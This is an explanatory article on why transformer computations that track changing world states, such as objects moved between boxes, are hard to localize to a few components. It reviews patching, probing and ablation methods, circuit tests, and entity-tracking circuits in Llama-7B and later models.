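# Why World-State Computations in Transformers Are Hard to Localize to a Few Components

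## What does it mean to localize a world-state computation?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes a text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. When the text describes a changing situation, a good prediction depends on the world state, which is the set of facts that hold after all the changes so far. For example, if a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat pocket and the story then mentions the drawer again, a model must somehow take account of the move to continue the story correctly. Each event that changes the world state, such as a move, a removal or a swap, is called a state update.

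Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a trained network carries out, and its usual first step is localization. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localization as finding the components of a network that matter for a chosen behavior, leaving aside what those components compute. To localize a world-state computation is to identify the components of a transformer that turn a series of state updates into a correct answer about the current state. Researchers hope for a short list because a person can study a dozen components one by one, but not ten thousand. For world states, the list is often long or changes with the method used.

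### How the parts of a transformer fit together

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. A series of layers then updates these vectors, each layer with several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), every head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. The vector at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and information stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called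 a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

An MLP works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. At position i the head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match with position j, the larger the attention weight A<sub>ij</sub>. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

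output<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at position j, and W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> are matrices that, once trained, are the same for every text and token position. The attention weights vary with the text, so a single head can do one useful thing at the word "Box", another at the last word of the text, and nothing of note anywhere else.

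### Two tasks

Most work on world states in ordinary language uses the box task, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. In their short illustration, Box 1 starts with a book, Box 2 with an apple and Box 4 with a brain. The text moves the book into Box 2, puts a bell into Box 4, and moves the bell and the brain into Box 5. It ends with "Box 2 contains", which the model should complete with the apple and the book. The full test has seven boxes, each holding at most three of 100 possible objects, and up to 12 updates before the question. Kim and Schuster generated the texts by program because a model could guess answers in natural text without tracking the objects. Eggs in a recipe, for example, tend to end up in a bowl. They also left out instructions to empty a box, because a model could ignore everything before such an instruction.

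Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, use three kinds of update: Put adds a new object to a box, Remove takes one out, and Move takes an object from one box and puts it in another. Some studies use no updates, so the model only has to link each object to its box, which is called entity binding. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied this easier task and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B.

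The permutation task keeps the state updates but removes the English. The model receives a series of instructions for reordering a few items and must give the resulting order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example with five items that start as ABCDE. Each instruction lists the new positions of the items in their current order. The first instruction, 42315, moves the first item to fourth place and the fourth to first, and leaves the rest where they are, which gives DBCAE. The next, 12534, moves the third item to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC.

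In the box task, the answer is always a word in the text, so a model might succeed by picking out the right mention. The permutation task doesn't allow this, because the order DBAEC appears nowhere in the input. Many other tracking problems, such as simulating a simple machine that switches between a fixed number of states, reduce to the permutation task once it has five or more items. Li and colleagues therefore treat it as a model of state tracking in general.

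### Patching, probing and ablation

To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers interfere with it while it runs and watch the output. Activation patching, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), replaces an internal value of the network with the value from a run on another input. Suppose the apple is in Box 1 in one text, the peach is in Box 1 in another, and the question in both is what Box 1 contains. A researcher runs the peach text, saves the output of one head at one position, and then runs the apple text with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the model's output shifts toward "peach", that head at that position carries information about the difference between the two texts. This test does not detect a part that does the same thing for both texts, such as one that recognizes that the question is about a box,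 even if the model needs that part to answer.

The direction of a patch can also change which components it picks out, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Patching values from the altered text into the original run tests whether the original values they replace are necessary for the right answer. Patching original values into the altered run tests whether those values are sufficient to restore it.

A patched value normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, such as from one head to the query input of one later head, and leaves all other routes unchanged. This can show whether a head influences the answer directly or only through another head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes from input to output, which lets researchers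 make more specific claims than a list of heads allows.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact, such as whether the apple is in Box 1, from the model's internal vectors without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but Li and colleagues point out that the model may not use it for its prediction.

Even to show that a model represents a world state, we need to check what the probe's test cases require. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on texts about seven beakers of colored liquid and recovered 75 to 76% of the beakers' states. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed these results and found that in 87.6% of cases the beaker either had not changed or had ended up empty. The probe was right on 86.8% of those cases and 3.1% of the rest, so almost none of its success came from beakers whose contents had changed and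 that still held liquid.

Ablation removes the information that a component carries by overwriting its output. The three common forms differ in what they write:

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes its output on another input, which makes it activation patching put to the purpose of deletion.

Replacing a component's output with zero may disrupt later components that depend on a typical, nonzero level of input, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between inputs, so the researcher's choice of inputs determines what gets deleted. For example, if every text in the comparison set asks about the last box it mentions, the ablation doesn't remove the information that the question is about the last box.

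### Circuits and three tests for them

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. They test the claim by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The standard tests come from Wang and colleagues, who studied a task with no state updates. In this task, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, must complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Below, F(M) is the performance of the whole model and F(C) is the performance of the circuit alone.

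Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps. Here F(M) was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87%. Prakash and colleagues use the ratio F(C)/F(M), with accuracy as the measure. On that scale, a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, which may itself often be wrong. Other researchers first subtract the model's score on a corrupted input, which makes the result harder to interpret as a share. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports a circuit that scored 2.15 on one multiple-choice question. The score was this high because the model did barely better on the real question than on the corrupted one, and the formula divides by that small difference.

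A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit containing only the first chain is perfectly faithful but omits the second. The completeness test detects this omission. It requires that, for every set K of parts in the circuit C, removing K from both C and the whole model M leaves them performing about equally well, so that the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small (∖ means "without"). If K is the whole first chain, the circuit is left empty and fails, while the model still gives the right answer using the second chain.

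A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, too many to check every K. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, the gaps stayed small. When they searched step by step for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. So the most closely studied circuit in a language model is quite faithful but incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own test.

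Minimality requires that every part of the circuit contribute to the result. For each part v, there must be some set K such that removing v as well as K gives a noticeably different result than removing K alone, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The definition includes K to handle duplicates, since in a circuit that contains both chains, no single part seems to matter until the other chain is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically check only whether a collection of parts suffices and don't claim that it is the smallest, so a smaller circuit than the published one may also suffice.

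### Components, nodes and edges

"Size" can refer to three different counts. For example, suppose a toy transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and reads a text of four tokens.

| Unit | What counts as one | Total in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Component | a head or an MLP, however many tokens it acts on | 4 |
| Node | a component at one token position | 16 |
| Edge | the output of one part feeding a later part, with positions ignored | 15 |

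If the head in the first layer contributes at all four tokens, it counts as one component but four nodes. The 15 edges connect six points (the input, the four components and the final output), each of which feeds all the later ones. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately raises the total to 23. Counting positions separately adds more, because a head can take information from four positions at the fourth token, three at the third, and so on, which makes ten links for a single head.

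The numbers of components and edges differ much more in real models. GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLPs) and, by Wu and Barez's count, 32,491 edges. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit of 26 heads as 1.1% of the model. That figure counts each head at each word as a separate node, and the circuit includes its heads only at particular words. The same 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads. Small percentages of edges can also mislead. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is small by current standards but has 386,713 edges, so a circuit with 1.3% of them still has about 5,000.

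In the box task, one component can have several jobs. A table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) groups the heads of the Llama-7B circuit by function, and head 23 of layer 11 appears in three of the groups. One group gathers information about each box, another finds the position of the right object, and the third passes that position on to the end of the text. The groups act at different tokens, so this head makes three nodes, and adding up the group sizes counts it three times.

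Automatic search methods often ignore positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that such a method includes an edge either at every token or at none. It also sums the edge's importance over all tokens, so a strong positive effect at one word and a strong negative effect at another can cancel. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, the list of the top 1% of edges changed by 17.1% depending on whether effects could cancel in this way. Repeating one method on different samples of the data changed the list by only 3.9%.

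Published counts also tend to leave out MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them in their main experiments, and Prakash and colleagues assume that all of them take part. Both teams therefore counted heads with every MLP in the model still running.

Researchers suspect three obstacles to finding a compact circuit for world states. The model may do the computation at many token positions, such as every mention of a box, so that a few components account for many nodes in the circuit. Several layers may repeat the same computation, so that it can't be localized to one layer. And when a researcher ablates one component, others may change their output and partly compensate, which makes the ablated component look less important than it was. Attention heads that compensate in this way are called backup heads.

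## How small is the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions?

Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that tracks which objects are in which boxes. With all other heads ablated, the model still answers questions about the boxes' contents as accurately as before. This is the best evidence that a language model can keep track of objects with a fairly small set of parts. But Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is old and small by current standards, and the texts describe no changes to the boxes' contents.

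Each text describes seven boxes, each labeled with a random letter and containing one object. It begins, for example, "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the description and after it in the final phrase. If the order were the same in both, the model could answer by finding the earlier words that match the final phrase and copying the word that followed them.

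### How the circuit finds an object

The 72 heads form four groups, which act at three places in the text.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers (D) | the box's letter in the description | gather information about the statement that contains the letter | 5 |
| Position detectors (C) | the box's letter in the question | find the position of the right object | 20 |
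| Position transmitters (B) | the last token | copy that position to the end of the text | 7 |
| Value fetchers (A) | the last token | attend to the object at that position and copy its name | 40 |

For the question about Box F, the structure readers act at the "F" in the description, where they attend mostly to the words of the same statement and add information from them to the residual stream. At the "F" in the question, the position detectors copy this information from the earlier "F" and output the correct object's position in the description. The position transmitters then copy that position to the last token, "the", because the model predicts the next word from the vector there. The value fetchers use the position in their queries, which makes them attend to "apple" and copy that word into the output.

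The object's name enters only at this last step. The circuit passes along only the apple's position, and the value fetchers take the name from the word "apple" itself, not from a copy stored at the letter F. A separate test by Prakash and colleagues supports this route. They stopped the heads at the last token from attending to a chosen earlier token. Accuracy fell when they blocked the letter in the question or the correct object, but not when they blocked a random token.

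They used desiderata-based component masking to find out what information each group of heads carries. A desideratum is a set of paired texts, with the answer the model should switch to if the patched heads carry a certain kind of information. Suppose the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other text puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. A researcher patches the heads' outputs from the second text into the first. If those heads carry the object's name, the answer should become "computer". If they carry its position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the original text. Another desideratum tests for the box's letter.

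For each group and each desideratum, the method uses gradient descent on 1,000 examples to learn which heads to patch. The training objective is to raise the logit of the target answer, with a small penalty for each patched head. Because the method chooses the heads together, it can find heads that change the answer only in combination, which patching them one at a time would miss. All 40 value fetchers carried the object's name, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters mainly carried position. The structure readers responded to none of the three desiderata, so the only evidence for their label is what they attend to.

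The four groups of heads are real, but their boundaries are loose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes two automated systems, both built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that reexamined each head. Both found several value fetchers that don't consistently behave as their label suggests. The paper also measures how similar two heads are by swapping their weights and recording how much the model's output changes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads resemble their own group more than other groups, the published grouping scored 0.17 and random groupings averaged −0.24.

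"Position" here probably means something like the number of the statement, counted from the start of the description, rather than a count of tokens. Prakash and colleagues patched the position transmitters between texts that differed in various ways and checked whether the answer moved to the object with the same rank in the list. It did so in 35% of cases when one text began with random words, and in 38% when extra words separated an object from its box. Adding a statement about a box at the start lowered the rate to 25%. When the statement about the box in question named the box before the object, the rate was 16%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven objects. Because the answer matched the predicted object in at most 38% of cases in any of these tests, this kind of position explains only part of what the model does.

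### From 1,024 heads to 72

Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit backward from the output, using path patching on 300 texts. They paired each text with a noise text that had random objects, box letters and question. They then patched one route at a time with values from the noise text and scored it as

score = (p<sub>patch</sub> − p<sub>original</sub>) / p<sub>original</sub>

where p is the probability of the right answer. A score of −0.5, for example, means that the patch halves this probability. The heads with the most negative scores on the direct route to the output became the value fetchers. The search then moved to heads that affect the value fetchers' queries, which gave the position transmitters, and continued back to the position detectors and the structure readers.

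These scores rank the heads but don't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues kept 90: 50 value fetchers, 10 position transmitters, 25 position detectors and 5 structure readers. They then pruned this list with a version of the minimality test. For each head v, they chose a set K of other heads from the same group, up to 30% of the group, and compared the circuit's accuracy without K to its accuracy without both K and v. If keeping v improved accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms, they dropped v. This removed 18 heads and left 72.

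The circuit was right on 66% of 500 texts when every head outside it was mean-ablated. The whole model was also right 66% of the time, so faithfulness was 1.00, though the choice of mean ablation can affect this score. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position had an average accuracy of zero, so the result depends on which heads the circuit contains. Because the faithfulness score compares averages, it doesn't show that the circuit and the model are right about the same texts.

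The published list has 72 nodes but only 67 distinct heads, because some heads appear more than once. Head 23 of layer 11 appears three times, and head 23 of layer 12 and heads 0 and 14 of layer 13 each appear twice. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads (32 layers with 32 heads each), so the circuit contains 6.5% of them. Counting every node as a separate head would give 7%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives the size of the circuit as 64 heads.

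The circuit looks far smaller as a share of nodes. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, a text with seven boxes has 53 tokens, which makes 54,272 combinations of a head and a token. The circuit's 72 are 0.13% of these. However, all 32 MLPs also run at every token, adding 1,696 nodes that the search never tried to remove. Prakash and colleagues kept the MLPs because they wanted to know how information moves between tokens, and attention heads are what move it. The circuit therefore shows which heads move the information, but not which MLPs transform it or whether most of them are necessary.

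### What happens when a group is missing

The completeness results are less clear-cut than the faithfulness score. Prakash and colleagues removed each group in turn from both the whole model and the circuit, then measured the accuracy of what remained.

| Removed | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Structure readers | 58% | 46% |
| Position detectors | 4% | 2% |
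| Position transmitters | 23% | 2% |
| Value fetchers | 19% | 0% |

The position detectors appear essential, since neither the whole model nor the circuit can do the task without them. Without the position transmitters, the circuit fails almost completely, but the whole model still answers correctly in 23% of cases, so heads outside the circuit can probably do some of the same work. Without the value fetchers, the whole model answers correctly in 19% of cases, which is only a little better than guessing among the seven objects. The circuit scores 0% without them, and the difference suggests that heads outside the circuit at least favor words for objects in the text. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed heads that contribute all along, or that backup heads may become active only after the removal, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

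Removing the structure readers does the least damage, perhaps partly because 8 of the 20 position detectors can't use their output. Those eight are in layer 8 or earlier, the earliest structure readers are in layer 8, and a head gets input only from earlier layers. Any positional information the eight carry must therefore reach them another way.

### 72 heads or 175?

The same study covers three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, which developers made by training it further on new data. They trained Vicuna-7B on user conversations with a chatbot, and both Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic data. For Goat-7B they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For FLoat-7B they let all the weights change. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes.

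Prakash and colleagues first ran the same 72 heads from Llama-7B in each of these models. Faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B. The circuit thus stayed largely intact through fine-tuning, but it did not reach the full accuracy of the two arithmetic models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. A new search in each of those two found a circuit of 175 heads, with faithfulness of 0.99 in Goat-7B and 1.00 in FLoat-7B. The table shows each circuit's accuracy in each model.

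| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B circuit (72) | Goat-7B circuit (175) | FLoat-7B circuit (175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% | 70% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% | 82% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. The drop from 82% to 73% when Goat-7B is limited to the 72 heads supports this. But the two circuit sizes aren't directly comparable, because they kept 200 heads before pruning for the arithmetic models and 90 for Llama-7B. Pruning only removes heads, so the Llama-7B circuit could never have had more than 90, even if the model uses more.

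The first row of the table supports the same conclusion. In Llama-7B, the 175 heads from Goat-7B reach 77% accuracy, 11 percentage points above both the 72 heads and the whole model. So Llama-7B contains heads beyond the 72 that help with the task. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it also contains heads that work against the right answer, and that the larger circuit outperforms the whole model because these are ablated. If so, 72 heads are enough to match the whole model only because the harmful heads lower its accuracy, and Llama-7B's full ability at the task depends on more than those 72.

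The larger circuits list many heads more than once. Goat-7B's circuit has 175 entries but only 151 distinct heads, or 15% of the model's heads. It is only roughly a superset of the Llama-7B circuit, since 54 of the original 72 entries reappear in the same group. Five heads that are value fetchers in Llama-7B are position transmitters in Goat-7B, although each group has the same function in both models.

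The extra heads did not make the circuits complete either. When Prakash and colleagues removed all 68 value fetchers in the FLoat-7B circuit, the circuit's accuracy fell to 8%, but the whole model without those heads was still right 51% of the time. This gap is more than twice as large as the one for the value fetchers in Llama-7B, even though the FLoat-7B circuit has a perfect faithfulness score.

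To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies the output of a head in one model into the same head of another model while both process the same text. When they copied the value fetchers' output from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' output also raised accuracy substantially. The patching could have failed, because fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama-7B couldn't use it.

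Prakash and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned value fetchers produce a better representation of the right object, but the experiment doesn't show that the value fetchers themselves improved. They act late in the computation, so their output also reflects any improvements in earlier components of the fine-tuned model. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that at least part of the improvement comes from those earlier components.

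### More than one way to retrieve an object

Seven boxes make a short list, and the circuit's reliance on position turns out to be less general than it looks. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 statements. Their texts also contain no state updates. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an object:

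- The positional mechanism finds the number of the right statement in the list and retrieves the answer from there.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the statement that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

Patching can show whether the model finds the answer by position, by name or by a pointer to the answer. Suppose the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the model uses the position of Ann's statement, which comes second in the second text, it should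 now answer "jam". If it uses her name, it should answer "ale", and if it uses a pointer to the answer, it should answer "pie".

With 20 statements, the positional mechanism dominated only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers were objects near the predicted position, as if the model encoded position only roughly. This imprecision grew with the number of statements. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-statement text made little difference, so the number of statements matters more than text length.

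Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the logit of the object in statement i:

Y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>pos</sub> · N(i; i<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub> · 1(i = i<sub>L</sub>) + w<sub>ref</sub> · 1(i = i<sub>R</sub>)

Here i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around i<sub>P</sub>, whose width σ depends on i<sub>P</sub>'s place in the list, and 1(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's outputs, and w<sub>lex</sub> and w<sub>ref</sub> also vary with the place in the list. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for the small Gemma model. The prediction that the model picks the object at i<sub>P</sub> scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assigning every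 object the same probability.

Word order also affects how much the models rely on each mechanism. Attention only reaches backward, so in a statement such as "The apple is in Box F", the model can't store the F at the apple's token for the lexical mechanism to find. When the answer comes first in its statement, as in the texts for the Llama-7B circuit, the models studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues rely more on the reflexive mechanism. For such questions, leaving out the reflexive term lowers the formula's score from 0.95 to 0.69, while leaving out the lexical term barely changes it. When the answer comes last, leaving out the lexical term lowers the score more.

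Llama-7B wasn't among the nine models, but these results fit the low rates at which patching its position transmitters moved the answer to the predicted object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same point, noting that earlier work found the positional mechanism in lists of seven only with low faithfulness. This is compatible with the circuit's score of 1.00, which shows that the 72 heads are enough, together with the MLPs, but doesn't show what information the heads carry. They may pass along a pointer as well as a position.

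Whether one small circuit can work for all lists depends on how many components the three mechanisms share. If the same heads carry all three signals, the circuit can stay small even as the mix of signals changes. If each mechanism has its own heads, a circuit found on short lists will leave out heads that matter for the middle of long ones, and a search that averages over all questions may miss heads that matter for only a few. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole residual streams, so their main experiments can't distinguish these cases. In the small Gemma model, though, the reflexive information at the list tokens mattered in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19, which suggests that at least some of the components differ.

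The same model also stores a copy of some of this information at a second token. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the key word in the question in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to just the token right after that word lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. But blocking attention to both lowered it to 8%, so the model could use the copy when the key word was blocked. A search that tests one token at a time would leave the second token out of the circuit.

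## What happens to the circuit when objects are added, removed and moved?

The 72-head circuit in Llama-7B copies an object's name from the sentence that placed it in its box. This gives the right answer only if no later sentence changes what the box contains. Tang and colleagues studied how CodeLlama-13B (a Llama model with extra training on code), the smaller Gemma-2-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B handle the version of the box task that includes such changes. In one of their texts, the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. A watch is then put into Box 1, the apple is moved there too, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order.

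The models often list a box's contents incorrectly after objects are added, removed or moved. For non-empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B gave the full contents correctly in 12.6% of cases after one update to the box and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B reached 91.3% and 57.3% with two worked examples, but only 28.8% and 26.4% without them, and most of the experiments on the models' internals used no worked examples. To trace circuits, Tang and colleagues kept only texts where the model's first word was right. CodeLlama-13B got the first word right in 91% of texts with one Put and 84% of texts with one Remove. The circuits therefore describe how a model begins its answer, which it gets right much more often than the full answer.

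### No running record of the boxes

If a model kept a running record of all the boxes, that record should be in its vectors by the end of the text. Tang and colleagues looked for it with linear probes at the last token, "the". For each of 100 objects, they trained a global probe to predict which box holds the object, or that no box does. A local probe had the easier task of predicting whether the object is in the queried box. A third kind of probe only had to predict whether the object had appeared in the text.

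For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy in every layer (chance is about 12%), while the local probes reached almost 90% (chance is 50%). The probes for mentions also did well, so the last token carries some information about objects in other boxes, but not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect what they need about one box once the question names it, rather than building up a world state as they read.

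The figure of almost 90% overstates how well the local probes work. If a text mentions nine objects and one is in the box, a probe that always answers "absent" is right about eight of them, or 89%. Two other measures avoid this problem. The local probes detected 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were there. That is far better than chance for 100 possible objects, but the probes still don't reliably identify what is in the box.

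There is also little reason to expect a complete record at the last token, because by then the question has named one box and the contents of the other six no longer help to predict the next word. A model could have built the record at an earlier token, so Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the box number in each update, where the model has all the information it needs to work out that box's new contents. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes detected only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their predictions were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. Even at the box number in the question, the probes for CodeLlama-13B detected 36% of the objects, and 9% of their predictions were correct. So the contents of the box become readable only in the last few words of the text.

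A model could still apply the updates one by one at the last token, with each layer or group of layers handling the next update. If so, the box's contents before the final update should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for the contents after each update to the box and tested them on texts that the model answered correctly. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, probe accuracy for the earlier contents peaked at about the same depth as for the final contents, but was lower. This would be expected if the model never computes the earlier contents and the probes can partly read them only because they overlap with the final answer.

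All of these negative results depend on linear probes, which can miss a state that a model encodes in some other way. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) also points out that a token can serve as an address that later tokens use to find a value, even if the value is not stored at that token. For example, the vector at an update might only point to the sentence about the peach. The paper makes this argument about tokens that come before the value, but it applies equally to a failed probe at an update. The probes also ran on Llama-3.1-70B without worked examples, the condition in which it was much less accurate, so the model may represent the state better when it does the task well.

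### Each phrase keeps its own piece

The phrases do carry information about the events they describe. Tang and colleagues trained 700 further probes, one for each pair of box and object, to tell whether the object is in the box, has been removed from it, or was never there. These probes were accurate about the pair mentioned in each phrase when applied at the object and at the box number, especially around layers 5 to 10. For example, a probe can detect from the words in "Remove the jar from Box 2" that the jar is gone from that box.

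When Tang and colleagues trained the probes to report the status of every pair mentioned so far, accuracy fell to about 33%, the level expected from guessing among the three options. Information about the jar, for example, stays in the sentence about the jar, and the next update doesn't add it to a growing record. A long text can have seven descriptions and 12 updates, so by the end the world state exists only as up to 19 separate pieces, and the model combines the ones it needs after it reads the question.

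The circuit can therefore gain nodes with every phrase, even if the same few heads and MLPs process each one, and patching one phrase changes only one piece of the state. The model stores "Box 1 now holds the peach, the watch and the apple" in a single place only at the very end, after most of the computation is done.

### Put: different heads at the start, shared heads at the end

Putting a new object into a box resembles listing the box's contents in the initial description, since both link an object to a box. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same heads for both. They chose texts with one object from the description and one from a Put operation, and ran path patching separately for each object. Both times, they found the four groups of heads known from Llama-7B.

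| Group | Description circuit | Put circuit | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers (D) | 10 | 21 | few |
| Position detectors (C) | 25 | 40 | few |
| Position transmitters (B) | 26 | 20 | a substantial share |
| Value fetchers (A) | 45 | 37 | the largest share |

These counts are for CodeLlama-13B, which has 1,600 heads. Each circuit contains roughly 7% of them, about the same share as in Llama-7B. A circuit that handles both kinds of phrase has to be larger, mainly because of the first two groups. Together, these groups have 35 entries in the description circuit and 61 in the Put circuit. The two circuits share so few of these heads that the combined circuit needs close to 96 entries in these groups.

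Different heads can still do the same job. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing one group of heads in the description circuit with the corresponding group from the Put circuit, and vice versa, and measuring how often the right object was still among the model's top two choices. The structure readers were the easiest to exchange, although the two sets share few heads and act at different words. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between groups followed the same pattern, and every group except the position detectors was largely interchangeable.

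The number of heads in a circuit again depended on the researchers' choice. Tang and colleagues ranked heads by their effect and cut the list where the curve of effects bends. In Gemma-2-2B, this gave a Put circuit of 33 heads, which performed too poorly. They then added heads until the circuit reached 90% of the model's performance, bringing the total to 41.

The two circuits share a subspace, or set of directions in the residual stream, at the last token. Tang and colleagues took the main directions along which the last token's vector varies and learned which of them carry the described object's position. Then they patched only those directions from a text with the phrases in a different order. This changed the model's answer to the described object at the new position, and patching the same directions worked equally well for the Put object. Directions chosen for the Put object also worked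 for the described object. The shared directions carry position in layers 15 to 25 and the object's name in layers 30 to 40.

The shared directions are expected given the shared heads, because two kinds of phrase can use the same value fetchers only if their positions are encoded at the last token in a format those heads can read. This sharing makes the last steps of the computation relatively compact, while the steps that bind objects to boxes in each phrase use more heads and more tokens.

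But the circuits explain only how the model can find each object, not how it would combine them in a full answer. CodeLlama-13B mostly failed to combine them. It gave the full contents in 19% of the texts with a Put, and usually named only the objects from the description or only those from the Put.

### Remove: a tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to trace because the right answer depends on the model leaving out a word, while activation patching is good at finding components that make a word more likely. Patching also needs a second text to patch from, and many natural choices make no sense, such as a text that removes an object that was never there.

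Tang and colleagues first compared an object's logit in texts with and without a sentence that removes the object. To their surprise, adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects, probably because it was a further cue that the answer should be an object. The removed object's logit rose much less, so it fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though by less, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question didn't ask about. Such an object isn't in the box in question either way, so the extra suppression does no harm in ordinary texts, but it suggests that the model marks the object as removed from the world rather than from one box. Most of the other models they tested showed the same effect, including Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which had no special training on code.

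The three-way probes had found a signal for "removed" at two tokens, the object and the box number. To test which of them the model uses, Tang and colleagues took the vector at one of the tokens, deleted the directions that the probe reads, and let the model continue. If the model relies on the signal at that token, it should output the removed object again, along with the other contents of the box. This happened when they erased the signal at the object token in early layers. Erasing it at the box number did not bring the object back, whether they did it in one layer or many, and neither did pushing the vector toward "present". Tang and colleagues call the signal at the object token a removal tag.

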